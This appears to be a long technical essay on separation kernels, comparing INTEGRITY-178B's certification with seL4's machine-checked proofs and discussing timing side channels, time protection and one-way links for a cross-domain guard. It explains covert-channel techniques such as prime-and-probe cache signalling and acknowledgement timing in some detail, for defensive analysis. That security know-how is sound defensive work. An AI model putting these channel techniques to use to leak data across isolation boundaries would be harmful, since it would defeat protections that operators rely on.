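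The hardware-dependent layer contains the C and assembly code that adapts the kernel to a particular processor and circuit board. The ACL2 model represents this layer's functions only by name and a few stated properties, which the main proof assumes. Reviewers examined the real code for those properties. They also compared every function with NIAP's list of good practices, such as avoiding pointer arithmetic, and recorded a justification for each point. A vendor can therefore move the kernel to a new board without redoing the ACL2 proof, but the code closest to the hardware, where a single wrong setting could expose a partition's memory, has no machine-checked proof.

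The model does not include timing. Green Hills Software's *INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel Security Target* (2010), which defines what the laboratory evaluated for the second certificate, describes an effect called jitter. If a program calls the kernel just before its partition's time runs out, the next partition starts late, by an amount that depends on the call and its exact timing. A hostile program could send a 1 by making such a call and a 0 by not making one, and a partner in the next partition could read the message if it had a precise enough clock.

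Green Hills searched for covert channels between partitions and estimated the worst-case capacity of each. For the channels that remain, the security target repeats the SKPP's assumption that any program running on the kernel is trustworthy enough, given the data it can reach, to outweigh the risk that it will exploit them. This assumption is awkward for a guard because hostile software on the secret side does not meet it. The builder of the harbour system would need to know how fast these channels can leak data and decide whether that rate is tolerable.

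### The certificates

NIAP issued the first certificate on 1 September 2008. According to sec-certs' *Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel*, it covered software version IN-ICR750-0101-GH01_Rel on one model of plug-in card with a PowerPC 750CXe processor. In July 2009 a maintenance update added a card with a newer PowerPC for the F-35 Joint Strike Fighter. NIAP's *Common Criteria Certificate* (2011), dated 31 January 2011, covers a later software version, IN-ICR750-0402-GH01_Rel, on the original card. Green Hills announced this certificate in March 2011.

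The second configuration was deliberately simple. The kernel needs only power from the surrounding machine. Optional device drivers run inside partitions without special privileges. Changing the partitions or permitted flows requires halting the system and loading a new image.

Green Hills Software (2011) advertised the new version's support for file systems, networking and the POSIX programming interface. But according to its security target, file systems and network software run outside the kernel, as separate programs in partitions. The evaluation covered the kernel's facilities for such programs, not the programs themselves. Anyone building a guard that receives messages over a network must therefore supply the assurance evidence for the network software, or arrange the partitions so that its faults cannot compromise the guard's security.

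Both certificates are labelled EAL6+, which puzzled Levin and colleagues. They had based the SKPP on the EAL6 requirements, added some from EAL7 and written many of their own, for example on hardware and secure start-up. The profile expressly claims no EAL because nobody had established where this combination belonged on the scale. When they asked NIAP where the label came from, it replied in December 2008 that the vendor's document covered the intent of all the EAL6 requirements and some from EAL7. Levin and colleagues objected that nobody had published criteria for such a judgement. The second certificate also has the label "High robustness", which is more informative here because a product could reach EAL7 without any examination of its hardware and would then not qualify as highly robust.

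### Why the NSA withdrew the profile

The SKPP was withdrawn in 2011, within a few months of the second certificate's announcement. The NSA said its SKPP evaluations had run into difficulties with keeping assurance up to date, and with scale, cost and complexity, on commodity platforms (ordinary mass-market computers). It listed an email to vendors, a set of questions and answers, and a March 2010 technical paper, *Separation Kernels on Commodity Workstations*, as grounds for the decision.

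The requirement to evaluate hardware helps explain these difficulties. Even for the simple PowerPC card, Green Hills had to supply specifications of the platform's interfaces, acceptance tests, security tests and a vulnerability assessment. A workstation has a far more complex processor, graphics hardware, controllers that can read memory without going through the processor, and built-in software from several suppliers. Any of these might offer a way around the kernel. Manufacturers also replace them often, and the old evidence may not hold for the new parts. A certificate could be updated for new hardware, as the first one was in 2009, but that update only covered a change from one PowerPC card to another.

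McDermott, Montrose and colleagues at the US Naval Research Laboratory reached the same conclusion in 2012. *Separation Virtual Machine Monitors* called separation kernels stronger than any alternative, but said that building them on modern commodity hardware could no longer be justified. It blamed "creep" in that hardware, presumably its steady growth in features and complexity. The researchers instead built a prototype separation virtual machine monitor, which aims to separate whole virtual computers from one another.

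This objection is serious for anyone who wants a proved kernel on an ordinary server, but less so for a dedicated guard, whose designer can choose a simple processor and keep it for years. In 2007, NIAP's report on the SKPP had already described the profile as suitable for rigorously defined applications and not intended for general-purpose operating systems.

The NSA had a second reason, which also applies to guards. According to Aviation Today's *Relevance of Separation Kernel Protection Profile for Avionics Systems Debated* (2020), the agency decided to stop supporting the certification of operating systems in general and to look instead at the evidence for a whole system in its setting. It still called separation kernels a sound design choice for security-critical systems and advised industry to keep consulting the SKPP when building them.

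### The dispute over the old certificate

Green Hills has continued to use the certificate as a selling point. In 2020 its marketing director, Richard Jaenicke, told Aviation Today that INTEGRITY-178 was the only operating system certified against the SKPP, and the only one certified at EAL6 or higher. Markus Jastroch of SYSGO, which sells the competing kernel PikeOS, replied that to his company's knowledge nobody had maintained the certificates since the withdrawal, so any flaws found since then would remain in the certified version. Jaenicke conceded that this was "technically correct" but called it irrelevant, because Green Hills uses the certified code as a basis, updates it for each customer and supplies fresh evidence at the same level. That may well satisfy a customer who can inspect the evidence. Everyone else has only the certificates, which apply to two old versions of the software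 and expired in July 2012 and, as sec-certs' *Comparing certificates* records, in November 2014.

Jaenicke also pointed out that CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, had no entries for INTEGRITY-178 or its multiprocessor successor, INTEGRITY-178 tuMP. *seL4*, a 2026 article by Gernot Heiser, one of the seL4 kernel's creators, nevertheless counts INTEGRITY among the commercial systems with critical vulnerabilities. Both statements can be true, because INTEGRITY is a family of products and Heiser does not specify which one he means.

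A flaw elsewhere in the family would not by itself refute the proof, because it might be in a network program or device driver, which the theorem does not cover. A flaw in kernel code that INTEGRITY-178B shares with the rest of the family would matter much more, especially if it let one partition read another's memory. It would suggest that the reviewers had missed a difference between the C code and the model, or that one of the proof's assumptions about the hardware was false. An empty CVE list is weak evidence that the kernel has no flaws. Green Hills does not publish the source code, and the kernel mostly runs in aircraft and military equipment, so few independent researchers have had the chance to attack it.

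## What the seL4 proofs cover and what they assume

The evidence for INTEGRITY-178B included a comparison of the mathematical model with the C code that people made by eye. The developers of seL4, a kernel from the Australian research laboratory NICTA and the University of New South Wales (UNSW), used a machine-checked proof instead. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes a chain of proofs from security properties down to the binary code that the processor executes. The proofs depend on assumptions about the hardware and about the few unverified parts of the kernel. Faults in those parts affected even the verified versions until 2026.

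### Capabilities

seL4 is a microkernel, an operating-system core reduced to the functions that need the processor's privileged mode. It has about 10,000 lines of code. Device drivers, file systems and network software run outside it as ordinary programs, and so would a guard. seL4 is a general-purpose kernel, but a designer can configure it as a separation kernel.

Access depends on capabilities. A capability is a token that identifies one object, such as a page of memory or a message channel, and the operations its holder may perform on that object. Programs cannot forge capabilities because the kernel keeps them in its own memory and programs refer to them only by position. Of the six system calls that Klein and colleagues describe, all require a capability except the one that gives up the processor.

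The harbour system could run on seL4 with two shared pages of memory and these capabilities:

| Program | Page A | Page B | Signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software for the secret network | write | none | may signal the guard |
| Guard | read | write | may wait for signals and may signal the link's software |
| Software for the outgoing link | none | read | may wait for signals |

The secret software writes a report into page A and signals the guard. The guard copies the report into its private memory, checks the copy and writes it to page B. It must copy first, because the secret software could otherwise change the report after the check. The secret software has no capability for page B, which corresponds to a missing arrow in a MILS diagram.

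seL4 also has an unusual way of managing memory. At start-up the kernel hands capabilities for all free memory to the first program, which divides the memory among the others. When a program later asks for a new object, such as a thread, the kernel builds it in memory that the program supplies. Many other kernels take such memory from a common pool. The secret software could then fill and empty the pool in a pattern, and the link's software could read the pattern from whether its own requests succeeded. Klein and colleagues found that dividing the kernel's memory between programs was essential for stating and proving the security properties.

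### From the specification to the machine code

The chain begins with an abstract specification, which describes the effect of every system call, including how the arguments are encoded in bits, but not how the kernel achieves it. For scheduling, it allows the kernel to pick any thread that is ready to run. An executable specification then fixes the method, which for scheduling is a search through queues ordered by priority. The team generated this specification from a Haskell prototype, then wrote the kernel by hand in C to make it fast. They proved in Isabelle that the C code refines the executable specification and that the executable specification refines the abstract one, so the abstract specification allows every behaviour of the C code.

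Each refinement proof relates the states of two levels. As a simplified example, the specification might keep the ready threads in a set, {A, B, C}, while the C code keeps them in a linked list. The two states correspond if the list contains exactly the threads in the set. When B stops to wait for a message, the specification removes B from the set and the C code changes several pointers. The prover must show that the list then contains exactly A and C, and that the two states still correspond after every other step the kernel can take.

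The seL4 refinement proof is a stronger result than the GWVr2 theorem for INTEGRITY-178B, which only limits the cells on which a result may depend. A routine that removed the wrong item from a list could satisfy GWVr2, because it would read and write the same cells as the correct routine. It would fail the refinement proof, because the list would no longer match the set in the specification.

The model of C is also closer to the machine. Memory is a function from addresses to bytes, and integers have a fixed width. If one line treats a length as signed and another treats it as unsigned, the two values can differ in the proof, as they can on the processor. To keep the proof manageable, the programmers avoided some features of C, including `goto`, calls through function pointers and taking the address of a local variable.

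The programs that the kernel runs may misbehave, so the model lets a running program change any memory it can access in any way. The proof therefore covers hostile programs as well as faulty ones. It also shows that the kernel never crashes and that every system call finishes. *The Proof*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the UNSW research group that created seL4, lists buffer overflows, null pointers and memory leaks among the errors that the proof excludes. The group finished the proof on 29 July 2009.

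seL4 has an optional fast path, 287 lines of carefully tuned C that handle the most common kinds of message. The team later proved that it has the same effect as the ordinary code, and in doing so found a few errors in rare cases. Fixing them at first increased the time to send a message from 224 processor cycles to 259, but further tuning reduced it to 227.

The compiler, which translates the C code into binary, could still introduce errors. The team first compiled the verified kernel with CompCert, a compiler with its own correctness proof, and the kernel crashed. The crash was caused by assumptions in seL4's linker scripts, the unverified files that determine where each part of the program goes in memory, and not by a fault in CompCert.

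The team then built a tool that compares the compiler's output with the C code, one function at a time. It takes the meaning of each instruction from a model of the Arm processor that researchers at Cambridge had tested extensively against real hardware. Automatic provers then try to show that the binary function does what the C function does. This succeeded for every C function in the original proof with moderate compiler optimisation, and for 214 of 266 with stronger optimisation. The researchers found no compiler bugs, only small differences between their interpretation of C and the one the compiler implements. The link between C and binary relies on several tools, so the result is not a single Isabelle theorem, but these tools are much easier to trust than a whole compiler.

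Klein and colleagues concede that the INTEGRITY-178B model is probably detailed enough to cover all the interesting behaviour of that kernel. They object that an error in the code could still invalidate the proof unnoticed, especially if someone changes the code but not the model. With seL4, a change that breaks the correspondence between code and model also breaks the proof, and the proof checker reports the failure.

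### Integrity, confidentiality and start-up

Code that correctly implements its specification can still leak information if the specification allows it. The seL4 team therefore proved security properties of the specification and used refinement to show that they also hold for the code.

The integrity proof dates from 2011. A designer first sorts the programs and objects into groups and writes a policy for which groups may read, write or signal which others. The authority confinement theorem shows that no system call by a confined program can give any program more authority than the policy allows. A second theorem shows that such a call can change only what the policy lets the caller change. In the harbour system, the link's software can read page B and wait for signals, but whatever it does, it cannot alter the guard's memory or obtain a capability for page A. The secret software can wake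 the guard with a signal, which counts as a permitted change under the second theorem.

Authority confinement mainly requires that no group has a channel for passing capabilities to another group, and that no confined program controls another group's programs. The designer can exempt a trusted program from these rules, but must then show separately that the program does not abuse its authority.

A proof of confidentiality followed in 2013, covering 8,830 lines of C by NICTA's count (NICTA, 2013). The theorem is a form of intransitive noninterference. Like Rushby's conditions, it compares two states that look alike to the observer, but it covers any number of steps from them.

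The original kernel did not have this property. Its scheduler chose threads by priority across the whole machine, so the secret software could affect when the link's software ran. The team added a fixed timetable for partitions, which seL4 calls domains, and kept priorities only within each domain. The theorem also needs several restrictions:

1. devices must not read or write memory directly;
2. the kernel must not deliver interrupts from devices, so drivers have to keep checking whether their device needs attention;
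3. no partition may be able to destroy an object it shares with another, because the other could notice;
4. programs that must keep secrets from each other must be in different domains.

Klein and colleagues regard such restrictions as normal for separation kernels, but the restrictions are inconvenient for a guard. A network driver can look for new messages only during its own turn, and each report has to wait for the guard's turn and then the link's. Letting the kernel deliver network interrupts may make the guard faster, but the 2013 theorem then no longer applies.

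These theorems apply to a system that is already running with the right capabilities. To set up that system, the designer lists every object and capability in a description written in a language called capDL. A start-up program reads the description and creates the objects. The theorem for this program, also from 2013, is that it either halts the machine or leaves it with exactly the objects and capabilities in the description, except that physical addresses may differ. As of 2014, the proof covered the start-up program's design but not its C code.

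A mistake in the capDL description can let data bypass the guard, as with any separation kernel's configuration. However, another theorem shows that a capDL description contains everything relevant to the access policy, so a designer can check it against the intended policy before the machine starts.

The seL4 Foundation, which maintains the kernel, says in *seL4 Version 15.0.0 Release* that projects that supplied their own domain timetable as a C file for the kernel must now set it in start-up code outside the kernel. Whoever reviews a guard therefore needs to check that the start-up code sets the right timetable and that no program can change it afterwards.

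### What an attacker gains if an assumption is false

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the remaining assumptions. One is that the kernel's assembly code, about 340 lines on Arm, is correct. Most of this code runs when a program enters or leaves the kernel. It saves one program's registers and loads the next program's, so if it misses a register, one program may read or change another's data.

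The seL4 proofs assume that the kernel switches registers correctly. On Arm processors in hypervisor mode, which supports virtual machines, the kernel did not properly switch PAR_EL1, a register that holds the result of an address lookup. With the right timing, an operating system in one virtual machine could overwrite the value that another was about to read. Because of the proofs' assumption, the fault affected verified configurations too. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes the fault and rates it as medium because the damage was limited to that register.

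The proofs also assume that the kernel correctly manages the processor's caches, which hold copies of recently used memory, and its translation buffer, which holds recent address lookups. If the kernel took a page from the link's software and gave it to the guard, but left an old entry for that page in the translation buffer, the link's software could go on reading the page while the guard filled it with secret data.

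A cache-handling fault affected all versions of seL4 on 32-bit Arm before July 2026, including the verified ones, unless they ran in hypervisor mode. A program could map a page, remove the table through which the kernel reached it, and then ask the kernel to clean the cache for that page. The kernel did not check that the page was still mapped, and the whole machine crashed. This simple denial of service was possible despite a proof that the kernel never crashes, because the proof assumed that cache operations could not cause a crash. The foundation rated the fault as critical. Exploiting it requires capabilities that the two standard frameworks for building seL4 systems do not give to their components, so a guard built with either was probably safe.

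The proofs do not cover the boot code either, about 1,200 lines that put the kernel into its first valid state. If this code left the secret software and the link's software with access to the same memory page, the system would be insecure from the start and the theorems would not apply. The proofs also assume that the machine has loaded the verified kernel, so they do not cover an attack that replaces the kernel's file.

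The proofs hold only if the processor and memory work as the model describes. In the Rowhammer attack, a program reads some rows of memory so often that bits change in neighbouring rows. If a changed bit belongs to a table that controls memory access, the attacker may gain access to another partition. Heiser's article *seL4* gives Rowhammer, overclocking and radiation as examples of misbehaviour that cancels the guarantees.

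The assumption about direct memory access (DMA) is probably the most troublesome one for a guard, because ordinary network cards use DMA. A malicious driver could make its card copy a secret page into an outgoing packet or overwrite the kernel. The foundation says that someone must formally verify any driver that controls such a device. Many computers have an IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits the memory each device can reach. It would block both attacks if set up correctly, but none of the verified configurations include it. The guard's builder therefore has to verify the drivers, avoid such devices, or rely on the IOMMU without a proof.

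The confidentiality theorem also assumes that the model includes every channel through which information can flow. The foundation acknowledges that this is false. The model omits time and caches, so two hostile programs that can measure time may be able to communicate through them. Time protection mechanisms address part of this problem. Hidden storage is a smaller concern. If the kernel read hardware state missing from the specification and passed the result to a partition, the specification would have to allow several visible outcomes, and the confidentiality proof would fail. But the proof would not detect state that the kernel never touches, such as an undocumented register that two partitions share.

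The proofs also assume that the team found every condition needed for the kernel to access its own memory safely. The kernel reaches this memory through the same address translation as all other software, and the team chose the conditions by hand. If they overlooked one, the kernel could write to the wrong place in memory.

According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional error in the verified code since 2009, although small defects have turned up in every class of unverified code in the same kernel. This is the project's own count, but outsiders have had ample chance to contradict it because the code and proofs have been public since 2014. The record is strong evidence that the proofs work, but attackers can also exploit faults in the unverified code. In the second half of 2026, the developers audited the code outside the proofs and released version 17.0.0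 with further security fixes. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the AI company Anthropic had reported a number of the issues.

### Which versions have which proofs

Each proof applies to one processor type with particular settings. The table below combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* and later news with Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*, which also lists a binary proof for RISC-V, an open processor design. "No" means these pages list no completed proof.

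| Version | Code matches specification | Integrity | Confidentiality | Binary matches code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 32-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | yes | no | no | no |
| 64-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | yes | yes | yes, since 2026 | no |
| 64-bit RISC-V | yes, fast path in progress | yes | yes | yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V, real-time scheduler | yes, since 2026 | no | no | no |
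| 64-bit x86 | yes, without the fast path | no | no | no |

Only the 32-bit Arm version in the first row also has the start-up proof. The full set of proofs covers a configuration for the Sabre Lite board without floating-point support. A configuration for another 32-bit Arm board, with floating-point support, has only the proof that the code matches the specification.

64-bit Arm became much more attractive for a new guard in 2026, when the company Proofcraft completed the confidentiality proof for seL4 on that platform. Users of seL4 on 64-bit Arm still have to trust the compiler. This is a real risk, since seL4 16.0.0 corrected a case in which GCC 14.2 mistranslated a system call on RISC-V.

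The proofs cover much less on an ordinary x86 server. They show that the kernel code matches its specification, but nobody has proved the separation properties for the x86 version. Support for virtual machines on x86 is unverified and has had serious bugs. Version 14.0.0 fixed a crash present since version 4.0.0 (seL4 Foundation, *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release*, 2025). Version 16.0.0 fixed a worse bug that let a hostile virtual machine and the program managing it together run arbitrary code in the kernel. A product description that mentions only "seL4" could refer to the x86 version or to the fully verified one.

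The real-time scheduler, called MCS, lets a designer limit how much processor time each program uses. It changes much of the kernel. Proofcraft has proved that the code matches the specification on RISC-V and is porting the proof to 64-bit Arm. Earlier in 2026, Heiser expected the MCS verification to be complete in 2027.

All of these proofs are for a single processor core. seL4 can run on several cores, but that version is unverified and does not support the domain timetable on which confidentiality depends. For now, a designer who wants the proved properties has to use one core. The developers are working on a simpler multicore arrangement called a multikernel, in which each core runs its own copy of the kernel. This resembles Rushby's separate boxes and lets them reuse more of the single-core proof, but they had not finished verifying it by late 2026.

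### The specification and the manual

Programmers who write guards read the seL4 reference manual, which describes each system call in English. The proofs connect the code to the abstract specification, but nobody has proved that the specification has all the effects the manual describes. In *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, Sison calls this the kernel–userland gap, where "userland" means everything that runs outside the kernel.

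To prove something about the guard, an engineer needs a precise statement of what each system call does for its caller. Such a statement, called a Hoare triple, has a condition that is true before the call, the call itself, and a condition that is true afterwards. For Recv, the call with which the guard waits for a signal, it might be:

```
before:  a signal is ready for the guard
call:    Recv
after:   the guard has received the signal, and nothing else
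         that it expects to stay the same has changed
```

The last part is easy to assume without checking. Suppose the harbour guard may release only one report an hour and keeps the time of the last one in its private memory. A proof that it obeys this rule requires that no call to Recv change the stored time. The integrity theorem shows that other programs cannot change it, but does not limit what the guard's own calls may change in the guard's memory, so the specification would have to be examined for Recv in particular. Sison's group found that even the simple case, with a signal already waiting, required new lemmas.

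A call to Recv is harder to reason about when no signal is ready. The kernel marks the guard as waiting and runs something else. Other programs may make thousands of system calls, and interrupts may arrive, before the secret software calls Signal and the kernel wakes the guard. The guard made a single call, but the existing proofs treat each entry into the kernel separately. A proof of the whole call must establish what the first and last entries do, show that nothing in between disturbs the result, and combine these into one statement. Sison found no earlier kernel project that had done this for a call that waits for another program. The closest was CertiKOS, another verified kernel, whose developers verified a call that waits for a device.

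The Microkit is a library that runs outside the kernel and is used to build seL4 systems from a fixed set of components. Its main loop waits for messages and passes each one to the right piece of code. In 2023 Paturel and colleagues verified this loop, but their proof assumed the Hoare triples it needed for seL4's system calls. Sison points out that nobody had proved that seL4 satisfies these triples. A guard built on the Microkit depends on the same assumptions.

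The gap affects any claim about the guard's own behaviour, such as that it releases only reports it has checked. It does not weaken the separation of partitions, and the secret software still cannot write to page B, whatever Recv does. Years of use would have exposed an obvious error in Recv, so a mismatch with the manual is more likely in an unusual case, such as when something cancels the guard's wait. If the guard then assumed that a new report had arrived because Recv had returned, it might process old data again.

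Sison describes the proofs for some important cases as almost complete, and the group plans to extend them to more system calls, starting with those that the Microkit uses. Until those proofs are finished, the builder of a verified guard can state the required triples as explicit assumptions and test them on the actual kernel.

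## Timing channels and one-way communication

A program can learn about another partition by timing its own work, even if the kernel never lets it read that partition's memory. The separation proofs for INTEGRITY-178B and seL4 do not rule this out, because their models contain memory and registers but no clock or caches. Researchers have since built defences that, as far as they can measure, close the main channels on suitable hardware. The proof that seL4 enforces these defences is unfinished.

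### How partitions signal without sharing memory

A processor's caches are much faster than its main memory and store data in lines, typically of 32 to 64 bytes. Two partitions that take turns on one processor core share its caches. Each can evict the other's lines but cannot read them.

Suppose somebody has planted code in the harbour system's secret software, and it has to send the number 40 to an accomplice in the software for the outgoing link:

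1. The link's software reads a large block of its own memory, which fills the cache with its lines.
2. When its turn comes, the secret software reads 40 lines of its own memory, which displace 40 of the link's lines.
3. The link's software reads its block again and measures how long this takes. Forty reads now have to go to main memory, so the total time reveals the number.

Secret software can send the number 40 to another program by evicting 40 of that program's lines from a shared cache. If a read takes 3 cycles from the cache and 50 from memory, rereading those lines takes an extra 40 × 47 = 1,880 cycles, which is easy to measure. This technique is called prime-and-probe. Each program reads only its own memory, and the contents of memory would be the same if the secret software had sent 7 instead, so a proof that compares memory contents in two runs finds no difference between them.

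Traces of what ran before also remain in other parts of the core, including the instruction cache, the translation buffer, and the branch predictors, which predict which way a program will go at its next decision. *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) reports attacks on several of these parts in CVA6, an open RISC-V core. The unprotected data cache carried 1.6 bits per use, and one of the branch predictors carried about 4 bits. If each partition runs for a millisecond at a time, the data cache alone can leak a 256-bit encryption key in less than 320 milliseconds.

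### Calculating the capacity of a channel

Real timing channels are noisy. Suppose the secret software sends one bit 1,000 times a second and the receiver misreads 10% of them. The channel carries less than 900 bits per second, because the receiver does not know which bits are wrong and the sender has to add redundancy to correct them. For a channel that flips each bit with probability p, information theory gives the exact limit:

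```
capacity per use = 1 + p·log2(p) + (1 − p)·log2(1 − p)

for p = 0.1:       1 − 0.332 − 0.137 = 0.531 bits
1,000 uses/second: 531 bits per second
```

With a good error-correcting code, the sender can get arbitrarily close to 531 bits per second but cannot exceed it. That rate is enough to leak a 256-bit key in half a second, but far too slow to leak terabyte-sized model weights.

The formula also shows why adding noise is a weak defence. At an error rate of 40%, the channel still carries 29 bits per second, and its capacity reaches zero only at 50%, when the receiver does no better than chance. Wistoff and colleagues reject caches that place data at random for this reason.

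Researchers measure a real channel by sending many random values and estimating how many bits each timing measurement reveals about the value sent. Because this estimate is rarely zero even without a leak, they also shuffle the measurements to break any link with the values, then calculate how large an estimate chance alone could produce. A result above this threshold indicates a leak, while one below it is consistent with no leak or with one too small to distinguish from noise.

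### Divide or reset

In *Time Protection*, Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018) proposed that an operating system should protect timing as systematically as it protects memory. Under their rule, the system must either divide each shared hardware element between the partitions or reset it on every switch between them.

Large caches outside the core can be divided by a technique called cache colouring. *A Usable System Model for Time Protection* (Sethu, 2025) uses Cheshire, a RISC-V system built around CVA6. As configured there, its last-level cache (the one nearest main memory) had 256 sets, each holding eight 64-byte lines. A line's physical address determines its set. A 4 KiB page of memory contains 64 lines, each in a different set, so pages fall into 256 / 64 = 4 groups, called colours, that never compete with one another for cache space. In the harbour system, each of the three programs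 could have its own colour, with one left over.

Colouring doesn't work for the small caches inside the core. They usually have only one colour, and the hardware generally indexes them by virtual address, which the program chooses. The kernel therefore has to flush (empty) them on every switch, along with the translation buffer and the branch predictors.

Flushing creates a new channel. If a program has changed data in the cache, the processor must first write the changed lines back to memory. The secret software could change many lines to send a 1, making the link's software start later, or few to send a 0, making it start earlier. The kernel prevents this by padding the switch, which means waiting until a fixed time has passed. In *Can We Prove Time Protection?*, Heiser, Klein and Murray (2019) leave the choice of this time to the system's designer. The time must cover the slowest possible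 flush and any delay caused by the kernel handling a system call or an interrupt when the partition's time runs out.

The kernel's own code can also leak information. On an Intel processor, a sender could still transmit 395 bits per second to a receiver whose memory had a different colour. It did so through its choice of system calls, because each call left different lines of kernel code in the cache. Ge and colleagues therefore gave each partition its own copy of the kernel, stored in memory of that partition's colour. Interrupts need similar treatment, since the secret software could set a timer to go off during the link's turn and encode a message in the exact time of the interrupt.

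None of these measures stops the secret software from signalling by submitting its reports early or late. The guard's designer has to prevent that separately, for example by releasing reports only at fixed times.

### What x86 and Arm processors lacked

Colouring works on ordinary x86 and Arm processors, but flushing was less successful. *Your Processor Leaks Information* (Ge, Yarom and colleagues, 2016) reports that every processor studied had at least one significant channel that could not be closed. *No Security Without Time Protection* (Ge, Yarom and Heiser, 2018) gives details for three Intel processors and one Arm processor, built between 2011 and 2015. The researchers used every documented way to reset the core and disabled data prefetching. This closed the data-cache channel on all four processors, but the instruction cache still leaked on three, and a channel through the record of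 recent branches remained on all four.

The Intel processors had no instruction to flush only the caches inside the core. The available instruction emptied all the caches, which could take 12 milliseconds on the oldest model, including the time to reload data afterwards. The Arm processor could flush its inner caches, translation buffer and branch predictor separately, but the flush did not clear everything that affected timing. Neither type had a hardware mechanism for padding. According to Sison, padding in software was nevertheless effective in measurements.

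A microcode update that Intel issued in 2018 in response to the Spectre attacks closed all the remaining channels in the study, although the kernel still had to flush every cache. Newer processors may be better or worse, so a guard's builder would have to measure the channels on the exact processor model.

Ge and colleagues also tested all the time protection mechanisms together in an experimental version of seL4. On an older 32-bit Arm processor, every channel fell below the noise threshold. On an Intel Haswell processor, one channel remained, through the second-level cache. It shrank when they disabled data prefetching, so the prefetcher was probably retaining information across domain switches.

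Both types of processor also lack a way to divide the bandwidth between the cores and memory. A program on one core can therefore signal to a program running at the same time on another core by varying how much bandwidth it uses. To stop a hostile sender from using this channel, the system must run only one partition at a time, even if the processor has many cores.

### A new contract with the hardware

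A processor's instruction set is a contract between hardware and software. It defines the result of each instruction, but not how long the instruction takes or what traces it leaves. A processor can therefore work exactly as documented and still leak. Ge, Yarom and Heiser proposed an extended contract with five requirements:

1. software can divide or reset every shared element that affects timing;
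2. it can divide any element that several programs use at once, and the hardware does not change the division by itself;
3. different programs never use an element at the same time if the hardware looks things up in it by virtual address alone, and software can reset it;
4. the manufacturer documents these mechanisms fully, and each reset takes either a constant time or no more than a stated maximum;
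5. the documentation states whether a reset clears traces of data, of instructions or of their addresses.

Manufacturers would not have to publish how their caches or predictors work, which they often regard as trade secrets.

Wistoff and colleagues implemented the reset for CVA6 as a new instruction, `fence.t`. Their first version cleared the caches, translation buffers and branch predictors, but the data cache still leaked slightly. The leak came from smaller parts, such as the pseudo-random number generator used to choose which cache line to replace. A second version cleared these parts too, but a leak sometimes reappeared. The reset signal reached different parts of the core at different times, so information could move from a part not yet cleared into one that had been.

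The third version reverses the approach by resetting everything in the core except a short list of values that programs are entitled to keep, such as the contents of registers. If a designer leaves a value off that list, a program breaks, and tests will probably reveal the mistake. In the earlier versions, a forgotten item left a leak that might go unnoticed.

The table gives some results in thousandths of a bit per use. The Intel and Arm figures come from the tests of the experimental seL4, and the RISC-V figures are for the third version of `fence.t`.

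| Processor and channel | Unprotected | Protected | Noise threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Haswell, inner data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Intel Haswell, second-level cache | 2,700 | 50.5 | 3.7 |
| 32-bit Arm, inner data cache | 2,000 | 30.2 | 39.7 |
| RISC-V CVA6, inner data cache | 1,629 | 21.9 | 27.8 |
| RISC-V CVA6, branch history | 3,933 | 0 | 0 |

Wistoff and colleagues conclude that the third version reliably closes all the channels they tested. One of their ten results, for the instruction cache, was 13.5, just above its threshold of 13.4. Noise probably explains such a small difference, but the result illustrates why measurement alone cannot show that a channel is gone.

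Their measurements also confirmed the need for padding. Without it, `fence.t` made one channel worse, because the length of the switch leaked almost 8 bits per use. The slowest switch took 21,755 cycles, so they set the padding to 22,000 cycles, and the channel disappeared. At a clock rate of 1 GHz and 1,000 switches a second, the overhead is about 2.1%. With a cache that sends every change to memory immediately, the switch has nothing to write back, and the overhead falls to 0.3%. Clearing the data cache with ordinary instructions took almost twice as long as `fence.t` and left at least about half of the original leak.

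The overhead is modest, but CVA6 is a fairly simple core that executes instructions in order. Wistoff and colleagues expect the method to work on more complex cores too, although identifying the values that must survive a reset may be harder there.

Cheshire adds a last-level cache that software can divide into sections of different sizes and flush one section at a time. Cache colouring allows only equal shares in fixed positions and cannot flush a single share. Selective flushing is especially useful when two partitions are supposed to communicate.

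### Acknowledgements and the Pump

Suppose the harbour authority also sends weather reports to the navy's secret network. This link carries data from low to high, so it leaks no secrets as long as nothing flows back. A data diode ensures this, but the harbour's computer gets no confirmation that a report has arrived. If the secret side reads too slowly, its buffer fills and further reports are lost.

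The usual remedy is for the sender to wait for the receiver to acknowledge each report. But hostile software on the secret side can then send a 0 by acknowledging after 10 milliseconds and a 1 by acknowledging after 20. If 0s and 1s are equally common, a bit takes 15 milliseconds on average, so secrets leak at about 67 bits per second through a link meant to carry only weather reports in the other direction.

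A buffer between the two sides can acknowledge reports itself, but only while it has free space. Hostile software on the secret side can stop reading until the buffer is full. Each new report then has to wait until the secret side removes an old one, so the secret side again controls the timing of acknowledgements.

Myong Kang and Ira Moskowitz of the US Naval Research Laboratory designed the classic remedy, the Pump, in the early 1990s. It is a buffer that delays each acknowledgement to the sender by a random time. The average delay follows the secret receiver's average response time over recent messages. The sender therefore slows down when the receiver does, and the buffer rarely fills, but each acknowledgement reveals very little about any one response.

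If the Pump averages response times over 30 messages, for example, and the secret side normally responds in 10 milliseconds, one response of 40 milliseconds raises the average only to 11 milliseconds. The random delays hide such a small change. The hostile software has to respond slowly to many messages in a row to send a bit that the harbour's side can recognise. The Pump reduces the backward channel without closing it. Averaging over more messages reduces it further, but the sender then takes longer to adapt when the receiver's speed really changes.

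### One-way communication in seL4

Time protection as Ge and colleagues designed it isolates partitions completely, which makes it unsuitable for a cross-domain system. Sethu's thesis extends it with one-way signals and one-way shared memory. The receiver cannot send acknowledgements, so the sender cannot tell whether a message has been read. The designer must either choose a sending rate that the receiver can always keep up with or accept that some messages will be lost.

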